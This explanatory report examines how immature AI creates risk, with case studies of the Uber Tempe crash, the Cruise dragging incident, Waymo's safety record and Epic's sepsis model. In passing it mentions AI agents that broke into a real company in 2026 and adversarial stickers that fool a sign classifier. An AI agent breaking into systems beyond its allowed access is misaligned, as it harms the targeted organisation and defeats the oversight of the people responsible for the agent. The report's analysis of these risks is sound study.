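# How immature AI technology creates risk: weak robustness, limited interpretability and unreliable behaviour

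## What it means for AI technology to be immature

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that perform tasks for which nobody has written full instructions, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, flagging a hospital patient who may have an infection, or drafting a legal brief. Most current systems are built with machine learning, in which developers collect many examples and an algorithm uses them to produce a model that turns inputs into outputs. Models can now do a great deal, but they still fail in ways that surprise their developers.

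An AI technology is immature when its failures are still frequent, poorly understood or hard to predict in the setting where people use it. The same model can therefore be mature in the hospital that supplied its data but immature in another hospital. Immaturity matters because it can lead to harm. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is something that can cause harm, from risk, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A car without brakes is a serious hazard, but on an empty test track it poses very little risk.

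### How a learned model differs from written software

Suppose a shop wants a program that refuses to sell alcohol to minors. If customers type in their age, a programmer can write one rule that refuses anyone under 18. Colleagues can read the rule, and a tester knows which inputs are likely to cause mistakes (17, 18, 19, an empty field, a negative number). If the program turns away a 40-year-old, the programmer can find the line of code responsible and correct it.

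Nobody can write a rule for judging age from a photograph, so developers gather photographs labelled with ages and run a training algorithm. The algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that turn a picture into an answer, until the answers mostly match the labels. The finished model contains no written rule about age. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) explains that developers can therefore express the specification, the statement of what a product must do, only indirectly, through the data they choose. The paper gives the example of a system built to find people in social-network photos, which may miss factory workers in protective equipment because its training data included none.

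In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for machine learning (ML), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) write that a short patch cannot remove all of a learned model's errors. The cause of an error is also hard to locate, because a model has no separate modules that engineers can check one by one. Some behaviour appears without anyone planning it. As OpenAI's GPT-3 language models grew larger, they gained the ability to do arithmetic, which nobody had explicitly taught them. After the release of a model that links images and text, users found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request produced markedly better pictures.

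Immaturity causes the most trouble in testing. Even for a task as small as reading a handwritten digit from a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, there are 256 to the power of 784 possible pictures, or roughly a 1 followed by 1,888 zeros. Nearly all of them are noise that no one will ever submit, but nobody can list the ones that people will submit. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. A driver should ignore a stop sign that is on a T-shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand.

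No one can test ordinary software or a learned model on every possible input. With ordinary software, a tester can group inputs that the written rules treat alike. If a rule sends every age from 19 upwards down the same path, one test can stand for all of them. Testers can't group a learned model's inputs this way, because it may classify one photograph correctly and a nearly identical one incorrectly. Steimers and Schneider note that changes too small for a person to see can be enough to cause this. They rule out complete testing for such systems and recommend field studies before release and market observation afterwards. They borrow this approach from medical devices, which also have to work inside something too complex to describe in full. Part of the testing therefore takes place in real use, on whoever happens to be present.

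### Five properties of a system

Reports of AI failures often run together several properties that can vary separately.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do at its best or on average | A model that passes a bar exam has high capability at bar exams. |
| Reliability | How consistently and predictably a system does what it can do, and how bad its failures are | A model that solves the same accounting problem eight times out of ten and invents a figure the other two times has poor reliability. |
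| Robustness | Keeping up performance when inputs or conditions differ from those of training, or when someone is trying to cause a failure | A robust sign-reading camera copes with snow, and with a sticker that a prankster has put on the sign. |
| Calibration | Agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right | If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. |
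| Interpretability | The degree to which people can work out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does | A doctor can read a ten-branch decision tree and see why it flagged a patient. |

Vendors sell AI systems on capability, but capability is a weak guide to the other four properties. Engineers also define these properties differently. Steimers and Schneider use "reliability" for performance under specified conditions over a specified time, and "robustness" for performance under any circumstances. They also insist that a trained model is deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, and they attribute behaviour that seems erratic to the complexity of the task. In practice, most chatbots are an exception because they pick each word partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently on a second try.

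A robust AI system must withstand both accidental changes and deliberate attacks. Accidental changes cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, for example when a factory replaces a sensor or winter changes the light. Sometimes the inputs stay the same but their meaning changes. If a model learned how far a worker must stand from a machine and the factory then speeds the machine up, the old distance is no longer safe, even though every sensor reading looks familiar. In an attack, someone searches for an input that causes a failure. Steimers and Schneider cite an experiment in which researchers put stickers on traffic signs and got an image classifier to misread them with a high success rate.

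Calibration matters because people rely on a system's confidence to know when to step in. In a common safety design, the system acts alone when its confidence is high and passes the case to a person when it is low. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, one natural measure of confidence is an input's distance from the boundary between two classes. Steimers and Schneider explain that this distance is meaningful only where there are enough training examples to fix the boundary's position. Where there are few or none, the position is largely an arbitrary result of the method, so an input can lie far from the boundary, with high apparent confidence, for no good reason. The confidence score is therefore least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs, which most need a person's attention.

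Weak interpretability seldom hurts anyone directly, but it makes a system's other weaknesses harder to find, to explain afterwards and to predict the next time. Improving interpretability often means losing accuracy, since simple models that people can read tend to do worse on hard tasks. A system can also give explanations without being open to inspection, and Steimers and Schneider warn that an explanation can be clear and coherent but inaccurate.

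### Immaturity in standards and safety research

In February 2023, ISO and IEC, two bodies that publish international technical standards, issued *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, which each organisation can adapt to its own needs. In *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, ANSI, the American standards institute, lists the seven sources of risk that the guidance covers: complexity of environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, machine learning itself, system hardware, the system's life cycle, and technology readiness. According to ISO and IEC, a young technology is hard to manage because risk managers normally work from records of what has gone wrong before, and for AI those records can be thin, while expectations about the future change quickly. ISO's general standard on risk management uses "risk" for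 good surprises as well as bad ones, but this report follows safety standards and uses it for harm only.

Steimers and Schneider, who work for the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, name eight sources of risk. Fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control are mainly ethical. The other five affect whether the system works safely: complexity of the task and its surroundings, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and technological maturity. Five of the eight have a close counterpart in the ISO/IEC list, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they checked their list against the work of the committee that wrote the standard. A better test was their comparison with real fatal accidents, which led them to add hardware, a source they had missed.

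According to one account, new technology may carry risks that are unknown or hard to assess. Mature technology comes with more data, so its risks are easier to identify, but people who have grown used to it stop watching for them. The account proposes judging maturity by experience on the market, or by hours of operation in a similar setting together with the incidents reported in those hours. It then offers six grades, from "emerging" through "limited" and "preferred" to "out of service". The grades are the weak part of the scheme because they record how widely engineers have adopted a technology, which can happen well before there is much evidence on hours and incidents. A language model that millions of people use at work would rank as "current", whatever its error rate.

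*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) draws on 40 interviews with 35 people in English healthcare, conducted between August 2019 and August 2021. Seventeen were regulators or standard-setters, and the others were developers, clinicians, managers and two specialists. One pattern Macrae drew from the interviews is "automation immaturity", in which systems fail frequently because they encounter situations or inputs beyond their current capabilities. A developer worried about mistakes caused by a single misplaced pixel. A patient representative, whose condition was so rare that a consultant with decades of experience had never seen it, doubted that an algorithm would do any better. A regulator asked when a model starts to decay after it is moved to a different population, and how anyone would notice.

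Macrae's remedy, "automation maturity", means ensuring that the system regularly encounters things it recognises and can handle. By this definition, a hospital can make a system more mature by restricting its inputs, without changing the model. The evidence comes from interviews about informed people's concerns and doesn't include a count of failures. The interviews also ended before chatbots came into general use.

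Engineers outside AI have used technology readiness levels for decades to grade how mature a technology is. Stan Sadin, a researcher at the US space agency NASA, proposed the first version, which had seven levels. KTH Innovation's *Technology Readiness Level* describes the current nine-level scale. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles; at level 4, they have validated the technology in a laboratory; at level 7, they have demonstrated a prototype in its operational environment; and at level 9, they have proven the actual system in that environment.

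The technology readiness scale suits a part such as a valve better than a whole system. In a survey of professionals who use it, the top four complaints all concerned systems: integration, interfaces, modifications, and the maturity of the whole. Learned models make this worse because their operating environment keeps changing and each retraining in effect produces a new part. Alexander Lavin and other machine-learning researchers have adapted the levels to their field, and their version lets a project drop back to an earlier level when new data or a failed review requires it. This is sensible because a model that has reached the top level in one hospital may need to start several levels lower in the next.

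### How a weakness becomes harm

None of these accounts says how much harm a given weakness will do. For that, four quantities have to be multiplied:

harm = uses × failure rate × share of failures not caught × harm per uncaught failure

The number of uses stands for exposure, meaning how often a technology is used and on how many people or systems. If the other factors are failures per use, uncaught failures per failure and harm per uncaught failure, the product equals the total harm by definition for any past period. Forecasts made with the formula can be wrong because they assume that a failure rate from testing, or a catch rate from a pilot project, will hold in wider use.

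An example with invented figures shows what can happen when a technology improves and spreads at the same time. It assumes that each uncaught failure does one unit of harm.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failures | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share not caught | 10% | 30% |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Harms per million uses | 1,000 | 300 |

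Version 2 fails a tenth as often as version 1 but causes six times as much harm in total. The last two rows are both correct, and people quote whichever supports their case. An individual user is more than three times safer with version 2, but the hospital network, regulator or insurer has six times as many harms to deal with. To bring the total back to 1,000 with the same use and checking, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to one in 6,000.

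The rise in uncaught failures from 10% to 30% is an assumption, but a plausible one. Steimers and Schneider expect people to become less watchful as a technology becomes familiar, and people who have seen 999 correct answers in a row tend to read the thousandth less carefully. Macrae's interviewees also worried about jobs that require people to watch a machine constantly. The fourth factor can change too. A mistake does limited damage in a system that only drafts text, but the same mistake can do much more in an AI agent, a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or editing a database.

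Other researchers have split risk in similar ways. Steimers and Schneider, following machine-safety practice, break the probability of harm into exposure, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. These correspond to the first three factors, and the extent of the damage is the fourth. Hendrycks and colleagues multiply a hazard's prevalence by people's exposure to it and by its damaging effect. In their example of a wet floor, a fan that dries the floor lowers the risk, as does a warning sign that people heed, and a young adult who slips is less likely to be badly hurt than an elderly person.

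Hendrycks and colleagues divide safety research into four areas, each of which bears on a different factor in the risk. Robustness research aims to make models withstand unusual events and attackers, which lowers the failure rate. Monitoring research covers anomaly detection, calibration and finding hidden behaviour inside models, and it mainly lowers the share of failures that nobody catches. Alignment research tries to make systems pursue what people actually want. It addresses failures in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, which can be costly. Systemic safety research deals with a system's surroundings, for instance by using AI to repair insecure software that an attacker or a misdirected system might exploit, which limits the damage. The match between areas and factors is loose. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues describe monitoring as reducing exposure, by which they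 mean exposure to the hazard rather than the number of uses.

No area of the agenda covers how many uses AI is put to. Companies and their customers decide that, sometimes with a regulator, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push them to hurry. They cite Boeing, which made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

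### Objections to the word

Some of the weaknesses above may never go away, although the word "immature" suggests that they will. Steimers and Schneider write that even good engineering and diverse training data bring "no guarantees" that a model will generalise to conditions in production. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks, and that huge collections of driving data had not made models robust to rare situations on the road.

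The lack of a guarantee does not by itself make a technology immature. Bridges and aircraft have no guarantee either, and people call them mature because their failures are rare and well understood. Cutting a failure rate a hundredfold, even without reaching zero, may be enough to protect against accidents. Attackers are a harder problem because they search for the failures that remain. If an input that causes a failure would occur by chance only once in a billion uses, an attacker who finds it can still use it every time. If any weakness proves permanent, it will most likely be this vulnerability to attack, and a lower average failure rate would be poor evidence that it had been fixed.

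Engineers can also work around a weakness that remains. Steimers and Schneider describe a robot arm that must never grab a person. Recognising people in every posture and outfit is very hard for a machine. If the engineers instead allow the arm to grip only a fixed set of workpieces, which they can specify completely, the recognition task becomes easy and the arm still never grabs a person. Learned models have the same limits as before, but the arm is safe to use. This works only where people are willing to accept a narrower use for the arm.

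Another objection is that the trouble lies with organisations, and that blaming immature technology excuses them. Technology is only one of five domains of risk in Macrae's framework, alongside structural, organisational, epistemic and cultural ones. He first built the framework by re-analysing the fatal 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. His interviewees described gaps in governance, little oversight between a device's approval and its use on a ward, health-service staff without the skills to buy and supervise AI systems, and managers tempted to use AI to cut costs.

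Arguments over whether to blame the technology or the organisation seldom end because the factors behind a harm multiply, so bringing any one of them to zero removes the harm. An engineer who says better supervision would have prevented an accident and a manager who says a better model would have prevented it can both be right. Since the blame can't be divided into percentages, it is more useful to ask whether a more mature system would have prevented the harm in the same organisation, and whether a better-run organisation would have prevented it with the same system. The eight cases that follow, from the Tempe crash to AI agents that broke into a real company in 2026, show which weaknesses have faded in newer systems and how much of the harm competent organisations could have stopped with the technology they had.

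## Driverless cars: the 2018 Tempe crash and the record since

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving software, eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

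The fullest record of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign legal blame. Uber gave NTSB investigators the car's data log, which let them reconstruct what the software computed in each fraction of a second.

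### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk, when the radar first detected her about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
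| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency |
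| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions already recorded for it) and a goal typical for that kind of object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated Herzberg as a new object. With only one recorded position, it could not calculate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software wrongly predicted that she would move parallel to the car, because vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally travel along it.

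Uber's software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough. The engineers had not designed the software to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because false alarms were common and would have made the car brake violently for no reason. The operator got no warning during the pause. When it ended, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alarm, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

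Removing the pause alone would have changed little, although it has attracted much of the attention. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, and at that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking it was allowed. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The software's real chance to avoid her was in the four seconds before the pause.

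The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the factory brake working. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got similar results on a track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. A small reduction in speed was enough in most cases because Herzberg was nearly across, and Tempe's police calculated that she needed only another 2.1 feet to avoid being hit.

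The operator, who was the last safeguard, had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react, which the NTSB judged was probably enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

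### How much of it was technology

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the automated system. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's thin oversight of testing. The software's failure to recognise a pedestrian appears among the findings but not in the statement of cause. The investigators reasoned that a system under development is bound to fail, so its danger depends on the safeguards around it.

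Three years later, Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, placed more emphasis on the technology. He re-analysed 48 public reports on the crash and described several technical patterns besides the "automation immaturity" that he later found in healthcare. In "hazard masking", a design hides a danger, as when the system discarded its tracking history. "Sensitivity smoothing" dulls a system's response to make the ride smoother, as the one-second pause did. "Autonomy reliance" means trusting the experimental system and switching off a simpler one that could have backed it up.

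Macrae also linked these design choices to pressure inside the company. According to press reports he collected, managers introduced targets in November 2017 that allowed one "bad experience" per ride, and engineers removed emergency braking a few days later. According to the same reports, humans intervened once every 1 to 3 miles in the weeks before the crash, and a car was damaged almost every other day. The damage figure is uncertain because Uber's records, which the NTSB examined, list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in about 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle had struck the test car.

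Much of the software's failure came from engineers' decisions. Telling a woman with a bicycle from a vehicle at night is a hard recognition problem, and the software did it badly. But engineers also chose to discard the tracking history, leave out the goal of crossing mid-block and restrict the brakes. They reversed those choices before Uber resumed testing in December 2018. By then Uber and Volvo had also found a way to run the factory brake alongside the self-driving system. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own repairs on the one case they were designed for, but the result suggests that a more mature system would have saved her.

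Better management would probably have saved the pedestrian even with the old software. Uber could have left the car's factory-fitted automatic braking on, or kept the second operator it removed from each car in late 2017. It also filmed its operators. In the ten months or so before the crash, occasional checks of the video caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's video.

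The situation was also a familiar one for Uber's cars, which had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included dummies that did the same. The distribution shift was a mismatch between the engineers' assumptions and the streets of Tempe, which the company already had the evidence to correct.

### A misread collision in San Francisco

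On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her 20 feet. The car had no passengers or safety driver. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers of his reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The reports are therefore more informative where they admit fault than where they excuse it.

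The taxi and a Nissan driven by a person had set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The taxi kept accelerating as she crossed in front of it, as its software predicted that she would clear its lane in time. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic blocking her way.

Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the paths its software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not check whether two other road users might hit each other. The Nissan struck her at about 22 mph. The taxi's software then stopped tracking her reliably, although she was only a few feet away. She fell into the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and braking immediately would have avoided the collision. The taxi sent its braking command about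 half a second after she fell and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Few human drivers could have reacted in 0.78 seconds, and Cruise argued that nobody could have foreseen the sequence. Koopman replies that there were earlier warning signs, since a pedestrian was trapped in traffic and a car was heading straight for her, and that some drivers would already have slowed down.

The taxi's response to the collision is harder to excuse. It ran over the woman and stopped, and its software classified the crash as a side impact. The taxi chose whether to stay put or pull out of traffic partly by where it had been hit, according to a recall notice Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off for the side of the road with the woman underneath it.

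One of the car's wheels began to spin because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software detected a problem with the car's motion and stopped it after 20 feet, though the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already moving. Fox Business reported in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* that the woman survived, and that Exponent also found an error in the car's estimate of its position.

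Exponent found no faulty hardware or software, meaning that every part worked as designed. It conceded, however, that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, in which the design itself is inadequate for the situation. Pulling over is sensible after a minor crash, but Koopman argues that this car should have waited for a person to confirm that it was safe to move. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars, which had stopped and blocked streets, may have encouraged designers to keep the cars moving.

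In both Tempe and San Francisco, the car's software lost track of a person its sensors could still detect. Uber had fixed this weakness in its own software five years earlier, but that did not fix Cruise's. NHTSA was also examining whether Cruise's cars drove carefully enough around pedestrians in general, after two reported crashes and two public complaints about cars pushing into occupied crosswalks. Cruise's recall covered 950 vehicles.

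Cruise made its position much worse by failing to tell regulators promptly about the dragging, which more than 100 employees knew about by the time it first met with them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, the company cut 24% of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

### How many miles make a safe record

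Crash investigations show how a system fails, but not how often. Developers estimate the failure rate by comparing a car's record with the miles it has driven, and they can use simple probability to calculate how many miles they need.

Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability *p* in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a developer needs a clean record that would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were *p*:

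e^(−*pn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the figure Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

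Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. If one person dies, showing this takes about 435 million miles. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which would mean 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

The derivation also assumes that every mile is alike and that the car stays the same. Miles driven on wide suburban roads are weak evidence of how a car will perform in a crowded city centre. A car with changed software, such as a retrained model, is strictly a new system, so a developer who wants to keep counting the old miles must show that the change made nothing worse. Minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure their rate much sooner, but it is hard to know how far a low rate of minor crashes predicts a low rate of deaths.

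### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the largest public record of this kind. Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo employees compared the crash rates of its cars over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the study in 2025.

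Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse than the human benchmark. The 95% confidence interval was 39% to 99%, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from moderate to almost total. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent, with an interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types in the study was significantly more common with Waymo's cars. By September 2025 the company had passed 127 million miles and was reporting reductions of similar size.

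These mileages are too low to show much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles and about 1.4 in 127 million, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could easily record none by luck.

Critics have focused on the human benchmark, which includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes, so a system could beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo also chose where and when it operated, and the study left out motorways. The study raised the human crash rate to account for minor crashes that people never report to the police, so its result depends on the size of that adjustment. Waymo also has to report slight contacts that a human driver would probably ignore, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

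Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on police reports. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than with human drivers. The gap was almost as large against drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, which weakens the objection about old cars. Waymo also took part in this study, so an independent study with full access to the company's data would add more than another of the same kind. Even so, the reduction in injuries is large enough that no single correction to the benchmark seems likely to remove it.

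### Failures that a good average hides

American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025 the federal regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin reported around twenty illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year, some of them after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars in December, and the investigators who had handled the Tempe crash began their own inquiry in January 2026.

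Each of these passes was dangerous whether or not it hurt anyone, but an injury rate counts only those that did. A fleet could pass every stopped school bus it met and still have a lower injury rate than human drivers for millions of miles, until a child stepped out in front of a car. Regulators found the failure because bus cameras recorded it and a school district complained.

The same month, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child, who had run out from behind a parked vehicle, suffered minor injuries. Waymo reported that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed. If so, the car may have prevented a worse crash, although this one still counts against it in the statistics.

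Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" steers and brakes but, like Uber's test car, requires a human driver to supervise it. In October 2024 the regulator began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it can prepare to ask for a recall. A system that relies on cameras can perform well over most of its miles but fail in the few with poor visibility, and an average over all miles will mostly reflect the clear conditions.

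### Whether to deploy imperfect cars early

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to more deaths. They modelled many possible futures for the United States and compared a policy of allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that waited for 75% or 90%. Under the 10% policy, fewer people died in nearly every future in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. The difference was often hundreds of thousands of lives. Self-driving cars on the road replace some of the worst human driving straight away, and the experience gained helps developers improve them sooner.

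If the cars are 10% safer and improve with use, the conclusion is hard to dispute, but the 10% is difficult to establish. Measuring a death rate to within 10% takes about 384 deaths, or some 35 billion miles at the human rate. A regulator following this policy would have to approve the cars before anyone could know that they met its threshold. The regulator could measure injuries instead of deaths, as Waymo's studies do, and Waymo's margin is wide enough to make that reasonable. In 2018, neither Uber nor anyone else testing driverless cars had evidence of this kind.

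Some companies also fail to improve their systems through use. Uber's operators repeatedly met people crossing mid-block, yet the software still assigned those people no goal, such as crossing the road. Macrae calls this "insensitivity to experience". He also describes a related "learning lag", in which a fleet produces surprises faster than anyone can study them. Driving more miles makes the lag worse unless the company also employs more people to study the surprises.

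Public trust is another weak point. Koopman warns that the wrong crash, badly handled, could threaten a company's existence and perhaps the whole industry's. If early deployment leads to such a crash and regulators then ban the cars for years, allowing it may cause more deaths than it prevents. Cruise lost its business after a badly handled crash, but Waymo kept growing in the same city, so the industry suffered less than Koopman feared. Much of the harm also came from Cruise's concealment, which the company could have avoided.

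Driverless cars can also change who bears the risk. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test. A policy that reduces total deaths can still shift some of them from drunk drivers and their passengers to pedestrians, and a count of lives saved does not show that shift. Kalra and Groves could answer that pedestrians already face risks from human drivers without having accepted them, and that fewer deaths overall will usually mean fewer pedestrian deaths too. For that answer to hold, developers would have to report pedestrian crashes separately, as Waymo does, and regulators would have to stop any fleet with a poor pedestrian record, even if its average was good.

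## A hospital sepsis alarm outside its maker's tests

Sepsis is a severe, disordered response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors are often unsure of the diagnosis at first because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes.

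More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which released software to predict sepsis in 2018. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input from the patient's record by a fixed weight and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, explains in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The software recalculated the score several times an hour, and each hospital chose the score at which staff received an alert.

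According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, many without testing it on their own patients.

### The test at Michigan

External validation means testing a model on data from a place or time that its developer did not use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, which had supplied none of the data Epic used to develop it. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Michigan sent an alert when the model's score reached 6, which happened in 6,971 stays. Sepsis occurred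 in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, and 843 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff therefore had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

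Positive predictive value depends on both the model and how common the disease is. If sepsis had been half as common at Michigan, and the model had caught the same share of cases and wrongly flagged the same share of patients without sepsis, only about 6% of its alerts would have been right. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the value measured at another hospital will apply to its own patients.

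Sensitivity and positive predictive value also change with the alert threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

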